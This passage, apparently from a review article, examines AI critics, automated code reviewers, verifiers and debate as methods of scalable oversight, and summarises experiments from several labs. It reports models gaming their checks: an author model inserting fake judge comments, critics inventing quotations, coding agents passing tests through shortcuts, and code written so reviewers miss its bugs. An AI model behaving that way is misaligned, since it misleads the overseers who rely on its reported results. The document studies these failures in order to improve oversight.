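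Even when a change perfectly matches a comment, the problem may have been trivial, or a colleague might have found it anyway. Inaction is just as ambiguous, since a developer who ignores a correct comment may plan to deal with it later. Trębacz and colleagues also note that code authors often use Codex to make the change, so the same model may raise the objection and write the response while a person only glances at both.

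Pull requests don't necessarily close faster when developers act on most of an automated reviewer's comments. Alenezi cites a reviewer at the manufacturer Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of the comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* summarises what appears to be the same deployment, covering 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer on average to close.

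These weaknesses would matter more if companies trained reviewers on developers' responses. Trębacz mentioned that signals from deployment could be used for further training. A reviewer rewarded whenever developers changed their code could learn to write persuasive but wrong comments, just as a critic trained on raters' preferences can.

### Do developers rely too much on the reviewer?

Developers can over-rely on a reviewer by accepting a false comment, or by treating a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz and colleagues warn mainly about the second. In the talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI had already started to see people depend on the reviewer in this way. OpenAI monitors how often problems still get through, and she described the effect as "not that prominent now". The later post says that fewer merged changes need bug fixes afterwards, but gives no figures.

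Over-reliance on an automated reviewer could cancel its benefit. Suppose that 100 pull requests each contain a serious bug, and that human reviewers working alone catch 50 of them. Then an automated reviewer checks the pull requests first and catches 40 bugs, leaving 60 pull requests that look clean. If people read those 60 as carefully as before, they catch 30 more bugs and 30 get through. If they trust the automated reviewer so much that they catch only 6 more, then 54 bugs get through, compared with 50 without it.

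Experiments have tested only parts of this problem. Jain and colleagues found that a fact-checker's wrong verdicts misled raters. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers searched less in the parts of a program that the automated review didn't mention. Neither experiment tested how people behave after a review that reports no problems, which is the most important case for a reviewer tuned to report a problem only when its confidence is fairly high.

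The output in OpenAI's guide may encourage this kind of trust. Besides individual comments, the model gives an overall verdict ("patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect") and a confidence score, and the sample scripts post both as a summary. Jain and colleagues found that raters over-relied on a verdict shown with a confidence score, but not significantly on a verdict shown alone. Professional developers may behave differently, and nobody appears to have run the same comparison with them.

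For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of the developers who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said they could leave small defects to AI review if they trusted it. This could be a sensible division of work or over-reliance, depending on how many of those defects the AI catches.

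Developers in the survey reported that AI review improved quality and speed, but worried about over-reliance. Those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. This doesn't show that AI review has no effect on that difficulty, because the busiest developers may be the most likely to adopt it. Newman and colleagues recommend that developers use AI review before submitting a pull request, so that they can deal with its comments first and the human reviewer sees better code.

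OpenAI and Anthropic both present their AI reviewers as additions to human review. Anthropic's system can't approve a pull request, and Srikanth describes Codex as "still an additional reviewer" alongside tests and required approvals. Meta has gone further with changes it considers low-risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that reviews and merges code automatically, combining a language model's review with risk scores and fixed checks.

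## What changes when no person reads the critique?

When no person reads a critique, it can affect training only through software, which can either return the critique to the author model and keep the revised answer, or turn it into a score to use as a reward. False comments then waste nobody's time, but nobody can dismiss them either. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, addressed this by training another model to check the critic's comments.

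### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Anthropic used model-written critiques in training before CriticGPT existed. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to make an assistant harmless without using human labels of harmful answers. The first stage ran as follows:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to provoke harmful behaviour, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
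2. The researchers show the assistant an instruction based on one of 16 principles, picked at random, and it critiques its own answer. In the wifi example, it objects that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The assistant rewrites the answer in light of the critique.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pre-trained model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

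There were 182,831 such requests, so the assistant wrote more than 730,000 critiques. The new model learned from the revised answers, not the critiques, so a bad critique did little harm if the revision was good. This seems to have happened often. In samples from their largest model, Bai and colleagues found many inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

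They also tried asking for a revision without a critique first. Critiques made small models' revisions more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large models. The researchers kept critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Saunders and colleagues had already found that a large model could improve summaries without a critique. *Reward Engine* (2026), a paper on building automatic evaluators, notes that simply prompting a model again can account for gains that researchers had attributed to critique.

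The second stage, reinforcement learning, used no critiques. A model used a principle to choose the better of two answers, and its choices trained a preference model, which served as the reward model. In one variant, the model reasoned in writing before choosing. Its confidence in every choice was then close to 100%, and limiting this to between 40% and 60% improved the results. Too much training against the preference model produced answers padded with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

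### Turning comments into a score

A later method derives the reward from the critique itself. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that first writes principles for the particular request, then critiques each answer by those principles and scores it from 1 to 10. A program extracts the scores from the text.

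The choice of principles can affect how accurately a model judges. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma-2-27B, the model that DeepSeek-GRM is based on, picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% when the researchers supplied only principles that had led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and 1.7 points from the filtered ones.

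Liu and colleagues therefore trained the model to write better principles and critiques. They used sets of answers in which they already knew which answer was best. The model received a reward of +1 if it gave that answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

The model writes a different critique each time, so the researchers can sample several and add up the scores. In this invented example, the model scores two answers four times.

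| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
| Answer B | 6 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 26 |

Answer B wins only because of the third sample. The researchers guard against such cases with a second reward model, trained to recognise whether a sample's principles and critique are correct. If this model identifies the third critique as faulty and the vote leaves that sample out, A wins by 22 to 17.

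DeepSeek-GRM's own training reward depends only on the scores. The model receives the full +1 when its scores favor the right answer, even if the critique gives a false reason. Nothing in this reward ensures that the critique accurately explains the scores, though it reads like an explanation.

### Checking whether the reported flaws exist

DeepSeek addressed this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a system for mathematical proofs. Training it required a verifier, an automatic checker that supplies the training signal, because a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is correct, and many proofs have no final answer to check.

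They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives a score on the same scale. Its reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|,

provided that its output had the right format.

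Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that gives the proof 0 but objects to a valid induction step instead still earns the full reward. To address this weakness, Shao and colleagues also asked experts to rate the verifier's analyses. They used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, also 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplies the verifier's reward. In the example, the false objection would get a rating of 0, and the verifier would earn nothing.

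With this addition, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier rated the quality, and training had rewarded the verifier for earning high ratings from it, so experts might have found a smaller improvement.

The meta-verifier also checks only the flaws that the verifier reports. Under its instructions, it must treat an analysis that finds no errors as reasonable on that point, even if the proof contains obvious errors. It therefore improves precision, which CriticGPT's planted bugs couldn't do directly. The verifier still depends on the correct score for each proof to improve recall.

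### Rewarding an author for admitting flaws

The proof generator, which is the author model here, writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. The verifier scores the proof, and a meta-verification score rates the assessment. If the format is right, the reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-assessment).

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. The table shows the reward in several cases, assuming the quality of the self-assessment is always 1.

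| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 1, but the verifier missed a minor flaw | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw that the verifier has found than for hiding it. But the last row shows that admitting a flaw that the verifier has missed lowers the reward by 0.12. The formula therefore rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right.

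### Labelling proofs without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and labelling took experts longer. The researchers therefore replaced the experts with a procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Several meta-verifications check each analysis that reports a flaw, and the majority decides whether it is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
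4. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

Repeated checking works well against occasional oversights. For the hardest competition problems, a proof counted as finished only when it had passed 64 analyses. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. If the flaw is beyond the verifier's ability to detect, however, each analysis may have almost no chance of catching it, and the proof will pass however many times the verifier checks it.

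Experts did check the final results, and judged that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses. These results are good evidence that training against the verifier taught the model to write real proofs.

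DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring and only DeepSeek's generator had been trained to score well with it.

### How much of debate comes back?

The meta-verifier adds a third step of debate after the answer and the objection, a reply that can deny that the alleged flaw exists. In the "/safedir" example, such a checker could have removed CriticGPT's comment about read-only mode, which the rater had to dismiss without help.

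McAleese and colleagues didn't know when a model that judges critiques would become worthwhile, but it evidently has for proofs. Shao and colleagues also found that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one and that models learn to check flaws from fewer examples, as recursive reward modelling assumes.

In a debate, the model that wrote the proof would answer objections and be rewarded for defeating them. DeepSeek's system does not set its models' rewards against each other in this way. The verifier gains nothing when a proof fails and does best when its score matches the label and its objections are valid, so no model is rewarded for exposing a flaw that the label does not reflect. Experts label examples before the automated rounds and check some results afterwards, but no person judges the argument over a particular proof.

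### Ranking answers that have no correct solution

For tasks with no correct answer, such as writing a poem, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had its model Kimi K2 judge its own work. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls the result a self-critique reward, although the training uses a ranking of answers rather than a list of flaws.

K2 writes several answers to a request, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics describe general qualities, such as clarity and relevance. Others forbid specific tricks, such as opening with praise for the question or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

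To keep the critic accurate, Moonshot kept updating it during training, using tasks with checkable results such as mathematics and code. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes this as grounding the critic's subjective judgements in verifiable data. These updates could plausibly help the critic judge factual accuracy and careful reasoning, but getting better at judging code may not make it better at judging poems.

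According to the report, its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident. They discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation even where caution would be better. A human rater might make an exception when the answer is uncertain, but an automatic critic can apply the same bias to every answer, and training then builds that bias into the model.

### Why the training verifier and the shipped reviewer should differ

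OpenAI also trains the model behind its Codex code reviewer to write code, using automated checks. Trębacz and colleagues argue against using the same verifier for these training checks and for code review, because the two jobs have opposite priorities.

| | Check during training | Reviewer for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Catch as many mistakes as possible | Earn and keep developers' trust |
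| False alarms | Acceptable | Costly |
| Knowledge of the task | Can include extra information | Often incomplete, so the reviewer must avoid assuming too much about intent |

OpenAI's formula for the value of a comment accounts for the human effort of checking it and the risk that developers lose patience and start ignoring the critic. Neither applies to a check during training, so suspicions too weak to show a developer can still be worth using.

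*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model that judges whether the tests for a programming task match the written instructions, so that the team can drop faulty tasks from training. Giving the model the correct solution as well raised its recall from 79% to 87% but lowered its precision from 79% to 76%, which can be an acceptable trade-off for checking training tasks. A model that reviews code for developers usually couldn't be given the correct solution, because there would be nothing to review if that solution already existed.

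Training can tolerate only some kinds of false alarm. Kimi K2's training compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same request. If a false complaint lowers all the rewards by 0.2, it does no harm because each answer's position relative to the average stays the same. If the critic complains only about answers that use an unfamiliar but safe library, those answers fall below the average, and the model learns to avoid the library. *The Verification Horizon* also warns that a check that rejects correct solutions teaches the model the wrong lesson.

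Trębacz and colleagues see a related danger in using the same verifier for both purposes. An author that over-optimises for the verifier's approval may become too cautious or adopt a style that frustrates users. OpenAI therefore treats reviewing for developers as a separate task in Codex's training.

### When the author and the critic are the same model

One model both writes and reviews code for Codex, so Trębacz and colleagues expect the two abilities to improve together. CriticGPT's training method didn't ensure this. But a model may bring the same misunderstanding to both tasks. If it wrongly believes os.path.abspath resolves symlinks, it could write the insecure "/safedir" function and then approve it.

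Separating the tasks of writing and checking helps with some errors. When DeepSeek's generator wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, without special training for this, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. The generator had started as a copy of the verifier, so a closely related model was able to find those flaws.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared 17 ways of having coding agents verify their work during use rather than during training. Instructing or reminding agents to verify their work produced modest average gains, which varied between models. The results favoured independent review.

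Giving the two versions of the model separate tasks can't remove a misunderstanding they share. In OpenAI's test with limited compute, recall fell faster on model-written code. That would fit with shared blind spots, but the bugs in that code may simply have been subtler.

The bugs in this test came from comments by an earlier generation of OpenAI's reviewer, so the test would leave out any bug that both generations miss. If there are such bugs, the test would overstate how good the reviewer is.

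Training against a critic can also teach a model to write code so that the critic overlooks its bugs, because this earns the same reward as removing them. The model need not intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever scores well. Trębacz and colleagues look for signs that the model has learned to "subtly game or avoid its own checks", but concede that there is "no clean direct measurement of this".

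OpenAI compares the reviewer's results on Codex's code with its results on people's code, and infers from the similarity that oversight isn't being meaningfully weakened. However, the comparison can't distinguish code with fewer bugs from code whose bugs are harder for the reviewer to find. Suppose the reviewer used to find real bugs in 30 of every 100 changes by Codex and now finds them in 15. Codex may have stopped making half of these mistakes, or it may still make them in a form that the reviewer misses. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need a list of bugs from a source that doesn't share the reviewer's weaknesses.

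### Can any fixed critic keep up?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that this difficulty affects every automatic verifier. People can't state everything they want from a program in advance, so tests, rubrics and reward models only approximate it. Training widens the gap, because the model writing the program learns to exploit the places where the approximation is wrong. The Qwen team compares verifiers on three qualities that a training signal needs.

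| Verifier | Cheap enough for large-scale training | Reflects what the user wants | Resists exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | Only a small part | Relatively well |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | Poorly |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

An automatic critic belongs in the second row. It can detect problems that no test covers, but as the author improves, it can learn to exploit the critic's weaknesses.

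The Qwen team claims that for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer could catch many known bugs using few resources. These claims are compatible because they are about different tasks. A critic can reject a program after finding one serious flaw, which can take little work, but to approve it, the critic has to establish that the program does everything the user wanted and has no serious flaws. A reward for finished code requires the critic to do both.

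Better checks can still make a large difference. The Qwen team found that coding agents sometimes passed the tests by illegitimate shortcuts. It added a judge of task quality and a monitor that examined the agent's whole sequence of actions rather than only the final code. Across three benchmarks, the rate of passing by shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate of legitimate solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so someone who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the agent had become worse.

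For web pages, the team's judge operates the finished page in a browser instead of only reading its code. Judges that only read the code tended to reward length, and the interactive judge did this less often.

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as the author improves, so developers have to keep improving the verifier too. DeepSeek did this by retraining its verifier on the generator's new proofs. *Reward Engine* is more cautious. It tests an evaluator against counterexamples before use, checks each repair against earlier cases, and then keeps the evaluator fixed while it is in use. The author can learn to exploit a fixed evaluator, but developers know which version they tested. Updating the verifier as the author changes can fix old weaknesses, but if the new labels come from the same family of models, the author and verifier can develop the same errors. Developers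 can detect this only by comparing the results with something outside the loop, as DeepSeek did when its experts read the competition proofs.

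## What is lost when nobody answers the critic?

In the most direct comparison so far, models judging code and puzzles were about as accurate after reading one critique as after reading a full debate. Replies to the critique helped in some other tests, especially with weak judges, and hurt in one. All of this evidence dates from 2026 and comes from tests with language models as judges. Experiments with human judges have compared debate with consultancy or with no help, so their results are not evidence about critique.

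### Critique, consultancy and single-turn debate

These kinds of help differ in who argues and who can respond. The table applies each to the question of whether GPT-4's "/safedir" function is secure.

| Kind of help | What the judge reads besides the code | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Comments on the function's flaws | Nobody can answer the critic |
| Consultancy | One model's case for a verdict, such as "it is secure" | There is no opponent, though the judge can sometimes ask questions |
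| Single-turn debate | One argument that it is secure and one that it isn't | Neither side can answer the other |
| Full debate | Several arguments from each side | Each side can answer the other |

In consultancy, the judge hears a defender but no attacker, which is almost the reverse of critique. If debate beats consultancy, the reason may just be that the judge needed to hear an objection, which a critique would also have supplied.

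The comparison also depends on how the consultant gets its position. In many experiments it has to defend an assigned answer, which may be wrong. In open consultancy it chooses which answer to defend, so debate has a harder baseline to beat.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long texts such as short stories. The debaters could read the text, while the judge depended largely on the passages they quoted. Parrish and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2022, with people as debaters and judges. Neither single-turn debate nor adding a second turn significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

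Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate had this advantage with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found an advantage with language models as debaters, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

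Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained a model to debate against itself on QuALITY, again with a judge that could see only quotations. They reported that this training made the judge more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). The debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the training taught them to argue well for either side. The experiment did not test whether debate makes a model choose better answers.

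These results may not carry over to a rater reviewing code, who can see the whole answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can also read the text. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper, included mathematics, code and logic tasks in which the weaker model acting as judge could see everything. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

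### One critique against a full debate

Elasky and colleagues also kept the whole answer visible, and they tested a critique separately from a full debate. One model wrote an answer and critiqued it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. They checked the judge's verdicts against hidden tests for the programming problems and hidden solution grids for the puzzles.

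The judge read the answer alone, the answer with its author's defence (open consultancy), the answer with the critic's opening comment, or a full debate with two more rounds of speeches. The critic's comment could approve the answer or object to it. The paper calls the third condition "opening-only debate", but it is a critique in the ordinary sense.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for incorrect ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all 100. The judge is right 70% of the time, but its F1 is 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

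| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Critique compared with answer alone | Debate compared with author's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.185 | +0.140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.177 | +0.140 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.140 | +0.157 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | −0.016 | +0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.023 | −0.002 |

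The gains in the first three rows are significant and those in the last two are not. The last two columns have different baselines, so they don't directly compare critique with debate, but the full scores for the first pair of models do.

| What the judge read | Original judge | Original judge, simpler instructions | Judge as large as the debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
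| Answer and author's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Answer and critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

Critique and full debate were statistically indistinguishable for all three successful pairs, and the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. The larger judge gained less from a critique because it was already better at judging the answer without one.

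More computing power doesn't seem to explain the benefit. On the code problems, the researchers added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer. This made no significant difference for the larger pair of Qwen models and made the smaller judge worse.

The extra speeches sometimes led the judge to a wrong verdict. In some cases both the author and the critic correctly considered a program sound, and the judge agreed after the critique but reversed its verdict after the full debate. The judge had often made up its own counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes.

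But this experiment gave replies little chance to prove useful, because when the critics were wrong, they had mostly approved a bad answer rather than invented a flaw. CriticGPT's search makes it keep commenting, and hallucinated bugs were one of its main weaknesses, so a reply would have more to correct.

### When the judge stops checking

Critique failed with two pairs of models in which the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and so had little to add. The judges also checked answers less themselves once a critic had commented. Elasky and colleagues measured this by reviewing transcripts of correct verdicts and recording how often the judge had worked through the answer itself.

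| Judge | Answer alone | Author's defence | Critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

These judges treated the critic's opinion as something to summarise rather than check, much as Jain and colleagues' raters accepted a fact-checker's wrong verdicts. Both judges checked more often after a full debate than after a critique alone. Hearing two sides may have made them less willing to take the critic's word, but it didn't make them more accurate. Each percentage comes from only 51 to 89 transcripts, so the difference for gpt-oss-20B, which is smaller than the one for Qwen3-4B, could be chance.

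On the pairs where critique worked, the judges checked the answer in at least 97% of the correct verdicts they reached after reading a critique. But with only five pairs, the experiment can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of a more capable critic.

### Does a reply expose false objections?

Kenton and colleagues tested replies during training, when the author and critic can adapt to the judge. They trained one model to play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, which stayed the same throughout, judged whether the author's final answer was correct, voting eight times on each solution. The author's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The shorter version of this game, a single critique, therefore uses debate's zero-sum reward, which CriticGPT's training did not.

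| Source of the author's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. It made a greater difference later in training. Without a critic, the author learned to add text disguised as a comment from the judge or a critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such text, and its accuracy later fell as its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

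A rebuttal from the author did not help this judge any further. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The rebuttal did help the weakened judge, which reached almost the same accuracy with a critique and a rebuttal as the normal judge did with a critique alone.

The transcripts suggest that the reply countered the critic's bluffing. The critic had learned to mislead the weakened judge by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem. When the author could reply, it used capital letters and accused the critic, but the judge paid attention to the mathematics again. The reply improved the verdicts, although neither side argued in a way the researchers wanted.

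The zero-sum reward partly caused the bad objections. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the critic often did so early in training but rarely later, because it received a higher reward when the judge voted against the author. With the normal judge, it complained about points such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In trials without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won on almost every problem. The other experiments limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which stopped this but could also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

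Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got mixed results from letting a model rebut critiques in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). The group approximated training by having a model write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model acted as judge and estimated the chance that each solution was right. The researchers measured how often the solutions it rated highest were correct.

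Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems. A critique reversed the decline, and a rebuttal from the author raised accuracy further, both on these problems and on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the author more likely to win. This would be expected if authors were persuading the judge to accept wrong proofs.

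The main test used only 28 questions, partly because each question cost about $500. The debaters wrote without reasoning first, so a critic often listed several mistaken objections before reaching a real one. The judge also didn't reason first, and gave its verdict in a single token. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a careful rater would respond.

The two projects also differ on whether the critic has to keep learning. Arcadia found that selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference, so an ordinary prompted critic was enough. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic was no better than no critic. Arcadia's selection process may have been too short for the author to exploit the fixed critic's weaknesses. A company that trains an assistant against a fixed critic for months has more reason to worry about the result from Kenton and colleagues.

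### Who gets the last word?

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a simple theoretical model to show why a reply can help in one case and mislead in another. Two debaters, who never lie, take turns revealing facts to a judge who updates correctly but has limited patience. If the right answer depends on no more than N facts, a debate in which each side can reveal N facts will reach it, because either side can reveal all the relevant ones. A shorter debate can end in a large error. The side that speaks second also has an advantage, because it can choose its fact after hearing the other's.

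With a critique, the critic always speaks last. Consider an invented dispute about whether a program is secure, in which every fact is true.

| Latest fact revealed | Reasonable verdict so far |
|---|---|
| Critic: the program puts the user's text into a database command | Insecure |
| Author: a filter first removes dangerous characters | Secure |
| Critic: the filter is switched off in the released version | Insecure |

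If all three facts hold, the judge reaches the right verdict by stopping after the critique but the wrong one by stopping after the reply. If the filter is on, the third fact is false, and the reply corrects a misleading critique. So one reply doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The exchange has to continue until neither side has a relevant fact left to add, or the judge has to investigate the filter.

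### What if the critic can change its mind?

In an ordinary debate, neither side can concede, even after hearing a convincing argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets both sides concede. Two models that disagree on an answer look for the premise or step behind their disagreement, which the researchers call the crux. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

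On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The researchers focus on questions where the two models disagree and one is right, so choosing at random would give 50%. Standard debate evidently gave this judge almost no useful guidance.

The judge benefits because it no longer has to settle every dispute. Ignoring rare cases in which it rejects an agreed answer, its accuracy is roughly

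P(models agree on the right answer) + P(models still disagree) × P(judge then chooses correctly).

Suppose the models agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 20% and remain divided in 30%. A judge who can only guess between their answers will be right in 50% + 15% = 65% of cases. In a standard debate, the models would always remain divided, so the same judge would be right in only 50%.

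This suggests that a reply might be more useful if the critic could read it and then withdraw a comment. But the method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is as vulnerable as debate to a fundamentally dishonest model, and agreement on a wrong answer would look convincing to the judge. Their method section defines two protocols, debate and disagreement resolution, and includes no separate condition for a single critique.

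### Debate with human judges

The CriticGPT plan relied on human raters, so results from model judges are only part of the evidence needed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people recruited through Prolific. In the main two, participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, such as mirror life. They then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each, of up to 100 words per turn. The consultant had to defend an assigned statement, which could be the false one.

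| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Accuracy improved significantly with debate (p = 0.028) but did not change significantly with consultancy. The debate group happened to start below 50%, though, so its expected accuracy would have risen to 50% even if everyone in it had answered at random the second time.

The percentages match groups of 92 and 80 people. With 92 people, guessing would produce a score of at least 57.6% about 9% of the time. The difference between the two final scores could also easily be due to chance. The experiment is some evidence that debate helps people correct themselves, but not strong evidence that it leaves them better informed than consultancy does.

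Combining the votes of several people after they had read a debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting them discuss the question as well did not raise it further. The main experiments had no group that read only an objection, so they can't show whether people benefited from the exchange or simply from reading an argument against a false statement.

Model judges gave less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. So a method that helps one model judge may mislead another, and neither result predicts how people will respond.

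### The obfuscated arguments problem

Better judges alone can't remove the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater's argument is too long for the opponent to find the mistake. Li and colleagues trace it to Barnes (2020), who pointed out that the original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, an opponent who has time to check ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one. If the opponent objects that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge can't distinguish this from an unfounded objection to a sound argument.

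Stopping after one critique prevents the author from replying with an argument whose faulty step is hard to find, but the original answer can already contain one. If the critic can't find the faulty step and reports no flaw, the rater sees the same result as for a correct answer and may approve the flawed one. Stopping early therefore mostly hides the problem. An assistant trained on such ratings can even get a higher reward by giving answers whose mistakes are hard to find.

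Li and colleagues' protocol shows how much a single critique leaves out. In their example about research papers, if each claim rests on 99 others for three levels, checking everything means examining 99³ = 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Even if each debate had a one-in-64 chance of finding a flaw, a few hundred repeats would very likely find it, while a critic that comments once gets one attempt at the first level.

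Elasky and colleagues write that the problem doesn't directly apply to their experiment, because its rules differ from those in the theory. The problem may also have been less serious there because a wrong contest program fails on some particular input, which the critic can give to the judge. Arguments about a program's design or long-term safety often can't be settled by a single example.

### How much evidence comes from real code?

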